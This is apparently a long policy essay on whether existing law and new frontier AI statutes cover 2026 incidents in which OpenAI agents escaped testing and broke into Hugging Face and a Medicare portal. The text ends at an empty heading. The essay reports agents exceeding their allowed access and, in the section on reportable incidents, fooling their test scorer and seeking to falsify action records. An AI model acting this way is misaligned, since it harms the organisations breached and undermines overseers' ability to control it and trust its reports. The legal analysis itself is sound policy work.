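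Affected organisations, like developers, may prefer silence. OpenAI lets each one decide whether and when to go public, and several have asked for confidentiality. While Services Australia was still investigating the Medicare breach, its security chief wrote that he would seek agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about it "without mutual agreement", according to tabled messages reported by Information Age. The Australian government later released 18 recommendations from its review of the breach but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

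Voluntary disclosure also affects what people are willing to write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. If legislators treat every disclosure as an admission of guilt, the companies that search hardest will bear most of the blame, and the next count may be lower for that reason alone. A legal duty to report would weaken this incentive to stay quiet. But it would not reveal breaches that neither the developer nor the victim had noticed, so its value would depend heavily on whether developers also had to keep good records and search them.

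## Whether existing law already covers frontier AI

People who want to wait before passing a frontier AI statute would still hold developers to existing law. Courts can already award damages for carelessness, prosecutors can charge hackers, and consumer agencies can pursue companies that mislead the public. If those laws cover the dangers of frontier AI well enough, a legislature loses little by waiting. The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of whether they do.

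### The case for general law

Technology-neutral law applies regardless of the tool used. A hospital that harms a patient through carelessness is liable whether the mistake began with a nurse or a computer. Australia based its National AI Plan of December 2025 on this idea. The plan, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, called Australian law "largely technology-neutral" and left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. Regulators would report any gaps to a new AI safety institute, and the government promised to intervene if they found serious ones.

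Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, said in May 2026 that Australia had no single AI regulator because AI would be in "every single part of our economy", as reported by MLex in *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). A medicines agency presumably knows more about a faulty diagnostic tool than a new AI agency would. A review had also found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as buyers of anything else, according to the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that the reviewers still thought the law could adapt, though they accepted that autonomous and opaque systems may increase the risks to consumers.

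In a 2023 white paper, Britain gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI but no new powers. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to rely on agencies that already know each sector and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

Existing law has the advantage that governments can use it at once, without a legislature having to define a frontier model or guess which capability will matter. New Mexico won its $25 billion judgment against Meta without a law on frontier AI. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times'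 *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

However, the Australian government's earlier *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". Ministers then worked on mandatory guardrails. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended pausing these until a review had shown whether AI-specific regulation was necessary as a last resort, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025).

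The legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) objected in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government had never systematically dealt with the problems it identified. They pointed out that Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. A statute or precedent can cover AI in principle without anyone knowing how a judge will apply it.

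### Hacking without a hacker

Breaking into a computer is a crime almost everywhere, but prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused intended or knew. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Australia's basic offence requires that the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

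These laws work well when a criminal tells an AI agent to rob a bank's network, because the criminal has the intent and the agent is a tool. They work much less well when an agent picks the target itself. The Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that "AI agents are a poor fit for offences of this kind." An agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent, so the prosecutor has to prove that the company did. Hattie expected this to be very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

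Australian law lets a court attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. In late May, three weeks before the Medicare breach, OpenAI staff had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet. A prosecutor could argue that the company tolerated the risk by carrying on. The defence would answer that knowing about forbidden internet access is very different from tolerating a break-in at a government agency, which is a strong argument.

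Prosecution would be easier under a lower standard of fault such as recklessness, which generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without justification. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, experts on a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October pointed out that some American statutes accept recklessness, but warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent did something unlawful. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that much of an agent's apparent autonomy consists of filling gaps in what people told it. That is a good reason to examine the developer's choices, though leaving a gap in an instruction can be careless without being reckless.

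### Did the Medicare breach break the law?

No one has established whether OpenAI broke the law. In September Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the breach "definitely does raise questions" about whether it had, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce to look into this, among other things, and commissioned a Rapid Review from its own agencies.

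Ministers have published only the review's recommendations, which do not settle the question. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, suggested that they withheld the full report for national security reasons. Information Age reported that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Press accounts differ on whether the agent broke existing law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, states that the agent got the data "without breaking any current law". The Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News describes the position as unclear. The Associated Press account is better supported, since the police have not investigated and nobody has tested the evidence against the existing offence. The proposal for a new offence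 doesn't settle the question, because a government might want one even if the existing offence applied but was too hard to prove.

Besides intent, a prosecutor would have to prove that the data was "restricted", because the basic offence covers only data behind some kind of access control. OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that its model had made the server carry out instructions through the public interface, "without a private account or password", according to an email quoted by Information Age. A prosecutor could argue that the model got around a control, but a defence lawyer could argue that there was no control on that route. More than five months after the breach, the affected government still cannot say publicly whether it was a crime.

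### Carelessness and defective products

A negligence claim does not require intent. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, listed its elements for the October panel. The defendant must have owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure must have caused an injury the law recognises.

Hugging Face would have a fairly good case on most of these elements. A developer that tests hacking ability can foresee that an escape would harm others, OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm, and it has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. The case is weakest on injury, because American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that costs a stranger money without hurting anyone or damaging physical property. Hugging Face is known to have lost credentials and code, and presumably lost a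 great deal of staff time.

In a catastrophe the difficulties would be reversed. Nobody would doubt the injury, but causation could be very hard to prove. Suppose a terrorist makes a pathogen with advice from an AI model, two textbooks and a search engine. The victims' families would have to persuade the court that the model's advice made the difference and that the terrorist's own decision did not break the chain of responsibility. If the terrorist had used an open-weight model that several people had modified, the families would first have to work out which of those people to sue.

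Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. A claimant can force a company to hand over documents once a case is under way. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore suggests that someone whose data an AI system exposed could also use the legally required breach notice to decide whether to sue. Both tools help only people who know something happened to them, and several of the victims in 2026 did not know.

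Product liability can remove the need to prove carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but a European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats it as one. Courts there will be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But the directive does not compensate companies, only people, and it covers only products that have been put on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had not been, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model.

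Contracts can shift the cost of an AI's mistakes from its developer to a customer that knows far less about the model. One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for such mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a clause can't stop a third party like Hugging Face from suing, since Hugging Face never agreed to it.

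### Consumer law and the California suit

The most ambitious attempt to apply existing law to frontier AI is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He claims the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. His office counts at least 80 incidents, many more than OpenAI has described in detail. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

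Foreseeability is central to the case. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but pointing to the rest of the industry is a weak legal defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, even though hardly any tugs had them, on the grounds that a whole industry can be careless. The California suit is at an early stage, and its allegations were untested when Bonta filed them.

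The fraud claim depends on what OpenAI promised. A developer that says nothing about its safety controls is harder to accuse of deception, so relying on such claims gives companies a reason to publish less. The unfairness claim avoids this problem, but a developer can't easily tell from the word "unfair" what it has to do.

Nuisance law fits the danger better, because a court can order a defendant to remove a hazard before it hurts more people, but its reach is uncertain. California courts applied it to three companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. If Bonta wins, California could get something like a safety rule for AI testing without a new statute. But a judge would have written that rule for one company, probably years after the attack, using evidence that the company is accused of withholding.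 According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Rieke expects it to look at a company's conduct rather than its model. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. This suggests that the agency thinks its powers may apply, but an investigation can end without a case and is not a sign that anyone broke the law. Under its basic power, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can order the company to stop and fine it for disobeying.

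### Regulators with no power before release

Sector regulators can act earlier than courts, but only within their sectors. Australia's medicines regulator can keep an unsafe AI medical device off the market, and its aviation regulator can do the same for aircraft software. Neither has authority over how a developer trains and tests the general-purpose model that such a product is built on.

In a 2025 report on Australian law that drew on 64 experts, Greg Sadler argues that nobody is in charge of the broader risks of general-purpose AI, though he accepts that the medicines and aviation regulators are the right bodies for their own fields. Most of the experts thought current law inadequate for all five threats they assessed, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). That page is a press release from people who wanted new legislation,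 and the experts may have been more worried than average. But readers can check whether a regulator is missing by looking at who holds which legal powers, without relying on the survey.

In July 2026, Charlton similarly separated everyday harms from frontier risks that could create new categories of harm, according to Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, but he still wanted existing regulators to handle AI safety. Most of the 2026 breaches were outside any one regulator's sector. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face during the company's own tests and training. Rules organised by use start too late to cover such breaches, because no hospital, bank or airline was using the model.

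### Shavell's conditions

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when the threat of a lawsuit controls danger better than regulation does in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four things that matter:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether it would actually face a lawsuit
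- how much each system costs to run

Companies usually know their own business best, and courts only have to act when harm occurs, so the first and last factors often favour liability. The other two can favour regulation.

A company liable for a disaster can lose no more than its total assets, even if the harm is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 billion precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Society saves an expected $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking. But a company with assets of $500 billion reduces its own expected liability by only $0.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion.

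This argument is strong for the worst disasters but weak for those that many frontier bills describe. A company with $500 billion could pay many times over for a disaster at the bills' $1 billion threshold. Bankruptcy would shield a small developer from liability at a much lower level of damage, but frontier statutes mostly leave small developers out. A legislator who relies on this argument therefore has to believe that much larger harms are possible.

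Shavell's point about escaping a lawsuit applies to smaller harms too, because liability does little to deter companies that expect nobody to trace the harm to them. The agency responsible for the Medicare portal learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it.

Developers know more about their own models than governments do, which would normally favour liability. But liability also depends on developers understanding the danger well enough to prevent it, and OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do. A regulator might not have predicted the attack either, but it could still have required an investigation of the June alarm that came before it.

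Shavell thought a society could use both regulation and liability. Regulation can set a minimum where liability is too weak, and the threat of a lawsuit can make companies go beyond that minimum when they know of a danger the regulator has missed. This works only if obeying the regulation is not a complete defence in court.

### Liability without a regulator

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks stronger liability could fill most of the gap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages.

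Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil argues that they should treat the training and use of advanced AI the same way. Hugging Face would then not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, but it would still have to show a loss that the court recognises. A judge might decline to apply the doctrine, which requires a large danger that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. OpenAI could say that better isolation would have prevented the attack, in which case the problem was carelessness rather than a danger that reasonable care could not remove.

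He proposes using punitive damages to address harm too large for anyone to pay for. If a court cannot collect after a catastrophe, it can charge the company in advance, when a smaller accident reveals that the company was taking the risk. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lesser accident through the same kind of failure. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion. To make the company account for that loss, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the lesser accident, because there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the accident happens and the court can collect.

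In theory this corrects the incentive without requiring officials to decide which precautions a developer should take. It also gives near misses a legal consequence. But if the lesser accident did $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be 1,000 times as large. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

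A harder problem is that the award depends on the chance of catastrophe, the point people disagree about most. AI experts and superforecasters differ eightfold on the chance of extinction, so the award would differ eightfold depending on whose estimate the jury believed. And a court can make the award before a catastrophe only if a smaller accident happens first.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money is available and give insurers a reason to inspect what they cover. The October panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide around $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. A similar fund could pay for a large AI accident but would cover only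 a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion loss. Insurers also lack the record of past claims they normally use to set prices.

The nuclear precedent also fits Weil's proposal badly because American reactors have both compulsory insurance and a safety regulator that can shut them down. Weil's ideas would make existing law much stronger, particularly for accidents that companies can pay for. But they would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous test, and compulsory insurance would itself need a statute.

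### Bills to extend liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in response to the breaches. Hawley argues that agents are products and that companies should pay when reckless design causes serious harm. He predicted that the threat of liability would make AI companies "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

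The Hawley-Murphy bill addresses the problem of intent. Operators would be liable under the federal hacking law if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop a violation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

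On that description, the Hugging Face attack would be a fairly easy case. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, and it was testing their ability to hack, so it could hardly claim ignorance. The main dispute would be whether its attempt to isolate them was a reasonable safeguard. The Medicare breach would be harder because that agent was only researching medical spending. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI had reason to know it could break into a website. Neither this bill nor the CLAIM Act, which also deals with hacking by AI agents, would cover a model that helps someone make a weapon.

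Australia's Rapid Review suggested a broader offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failed to "take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent on the part of an AI agent or the person who started it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials, and a company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery.

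The AI version is only an option that officials are studying. The published wording does not specify how serious the harm must be, so it is uncertain whether a breach as minor as the Medicare one would count. It also does not define "reasonable steps". With bribery, companies can draw on published guidance and years of practice in other countries, but nobody has comparable experience of containing AI agents. A court could judge a developer's precautions much more easily if a standard for testing and monitoring agents already existed.

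According to HeadTopics, the review also recommended compulsory reporting within a fixed time, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Without that protection, the new offence would give developers another reason not to search their own records for breaches.

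## The duties already in force and their record

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator behind the Illinois act, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The European Union and South Korea also put duties on the developers of the largest models. The record is short because California's SB 53, the oldest of the state laws, has been in force for only eleven months.

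### What each law requires

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
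| New York RAISE Act | Same | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports, disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | California's duties, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | Same as New York | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
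| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None, as they cover auditors | State criteria for verification organisations; a register of AI auditors | None | Loss of designation or registration | Criteria by January 2028, register by January 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
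| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report results to the ministry | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026; fines postponed for at least a year |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. One whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. The fines in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but none of the three acts sets a fine for failing to do so.

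All three are process laws. None of them includes SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

New York's law began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 copy much of SB 53. They cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final act has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gave a new office in its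 Department of Financial Services power to write rules.

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator, the European Commission, much more power. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if other measures fail, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

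South Korea's act also covers frontier developers, but a fine of about $20,000 is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. A developer that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem.

### How the duties work

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its security for unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. This approach is close to the middle option that Transformer favoured during the SB 1047 debate, and it has the same weakness, since a developer can set its thresholds too high to matter. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification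 within 30 days.

Publication makes it somewhat harder for a company to get away with a poor framework, because outsiders can compare it with other companies' frameworks. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers cannot easily avoid this rule by saying less, as they can with consumer law, because SB 53 requires them to describe their safety practices.

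A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in the system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a model.

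Developers do not need a transparency report for a model they use only internally. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule themselves, whereas developers in New York and Illinois need the regulator's agreement. This duty matters because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. However, the summary can only be as informative as the assessment, which the company carries out itself.

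California's act protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These protections are strong, but an engineer in another department who noticed an escaped AI agent would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

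Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with its framework and transparency requirements. The auditor must also examine the developer's internal controls and who is in charge of them. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

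Illinois auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid them to take notes or make copies. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted audit report. The law allows redactions for trade secrets and security, which are reasonable grounds, but the officials enforcing it should probably see what the company's own auditor saw.

California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. It expressly does not require any developer to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer may still want an audit, because a court can consider it as evidence if someone sues over harm from the model. The companion law bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).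 If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a way to check who is doing them.

### Whether the 2026 intrusions were reportable

Although SB 53 is an ex ante law, its duty to report incidents mostly applies after harm has occurred. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm. These are theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The intrusions of 2026 fit none of the three, because nobody has reported a death, an injury or a loss near $1 billion from them.

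The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* omits this category and describes the duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised.

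The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify under the fourth category. The agents fooled the program that scored their test and looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. The exception for deception tests probably would not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that small falsifications by agents seeking a better score do not demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths. The Medicare and Anthropic cases are much less likely to qualify, because the agents in those cases are not known to have deceived their developers.

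New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have made any more of these cases reportable. A shorter deadline does require companies to report sooner when an incident is reportable. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, and the deadline had run from 12 August, when OpenAI documented it, the report would have been due by 27 August under California's 15-day limit and by 15 August under a 72-hour limit. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September.

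Even then, the report would have gone to officials in California, New York or Illinois. None of the three acts requires a developer whose model breaks into an organisation to tell that organisation. The Australian government could have remained unaware while OpenAI complied fully with American law. A law meant to limit damage from escaped agents needs both a broader definition of an incident and a duty to notify victims.

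Governor Gavin Newsom evidently thought the definition too narrow. In September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. In the same order, he asked for advice on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and a compulsory shutdown mechanism. CalMatters noted that several of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

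### What developers and officials have done

The most visible result of the laws so far is the frameworks that companies have published. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match all three states' requirements, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq (2026).

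It is hard to know how much the laws changed the companies' behaviour, since the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The law may therefore affect the leading companies mainly by preventing them from quietly ceasing to publish. It could change more at companies that had published little.

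A framework that a company wrote can be difficult to enforce because a regulator must first determine what the company promised. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when strong hacking ability came with a high degree of autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied.

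Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and the fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the fine, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's limit for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. A fine under SB 53 is probably less of a threat to a large developer than bad publicity, or than the older laws on nuisance and unfair competition that California is using against OpenAI.

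The public cannot yet check how well incident reporting works. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' disclosures and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. California must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. These summaries should be useful, but because of how an incident is defined, a summary for 2026 could list none and still be consistent with everything that happened at OpenAI and Anthropic that year.

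Law firms disagree on when the duty to report incidents begins in Illinois. National Law Review (2026) gives January 2028. January 2027 is the better reading, because the act takes effect then and sets a later date for the framework and the audit but not for incident reports.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

The thresholds keep the laws narrow. When Illinois passed its act, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projections are right and the threshold doesn't change, laws meant for the most advanced models will increasingly cover far less advanced ones.

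Critics also worry that compute thresholds miss some capable models, such as DeepSeek's V3, the inexpensive Chinese model that led many people to doubt such thresholds. Researchers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A small model can also become more capable with little additional training computation, by learning from a large model's outputs or by using more computation on each answer.

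The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, for such thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism that year by proposing the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then choose safeguards by testing what those models can do. This defence, like the similar one by Casper and colleagues, works for the state laws, where crossing the threshold mainly brings paperwork.

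A threshold does not catch dangerous models that fall below it. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model as posing systemic risk even if it used fewer than 10^25 operations, and it can update the threshold without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

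The revenue threshold spares small companies, which would find compliance hardest to afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most powerful models, but if it sold nothing, it would not have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states. A test based on spending, such as the $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047, would cover that company sooner.

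### What the laws cost

The best-known figure in the debate over costs comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

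Federal taxes take about 17% of American output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue requires roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, or a little under 1% of the country's likely output in those years. State AI laws would have to slow adoption a great deal to cause a loss of that size.

Even if the estimate were correct, it would reveal little about frontier statutes. Wagener's analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, a much larger group than the three acts discussed here. SB 53 places no duties on a shop or hospital that uses AI, so it seems unlikely to delay adoption much, except perhaps by raising the price of a model or postponing its release. The figure also estimates only the effect on the federal budget and does not compare the laws' costs with the harm they might prevent.

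More direct evidence points to a small burden for companies that already comply elsewhere. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects existing programmes to meet most of the Illinois requirements with "only modest adjustments". The firm makes an exception for the audit, because few candidates have both formal audit experience and expertise in AI safety. Scarce auditors could charge a lot, so the cost of compliance in Illinois may rise noticeably in 2028. These are a law firm's expectations for its clients, and a study of what developers spent would be more reliable.

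State governments spend money too. An early version of the auditor register would have cost California $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their frontier laws. If a programme cost $10 million a year and only five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million.

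Differences between the state laws add some expense. A company has to file a disclosure statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, and it has 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in Illinois and New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law as "another unique state standard" for this reason. The problem is modest for these three acts because a developer can follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere. It would become serious if states imposed conflicting duties.

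Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation, according to the reporter Rebecca Kern in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act. This is good evidence that the two companies expected a tolerable burden, but weaker evidence that the laws are well designed, because large companies have reasons to support rules that are mild or that smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

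Companies have delayed AI releases because of regulation, mostly in Europe. In 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both disputes were mainly about personal data. They show that regulation can delay or block users' access to a product, but they are poor evidence about the effect of publishing a safety framework.

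Mondaq interprets the state laws as applying to any major developer whose models are available to people in the state, so a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would have the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. A ban on training within a state's borders would give developers a much stronger reason to leave.

### Whether regulation hands the lead to China

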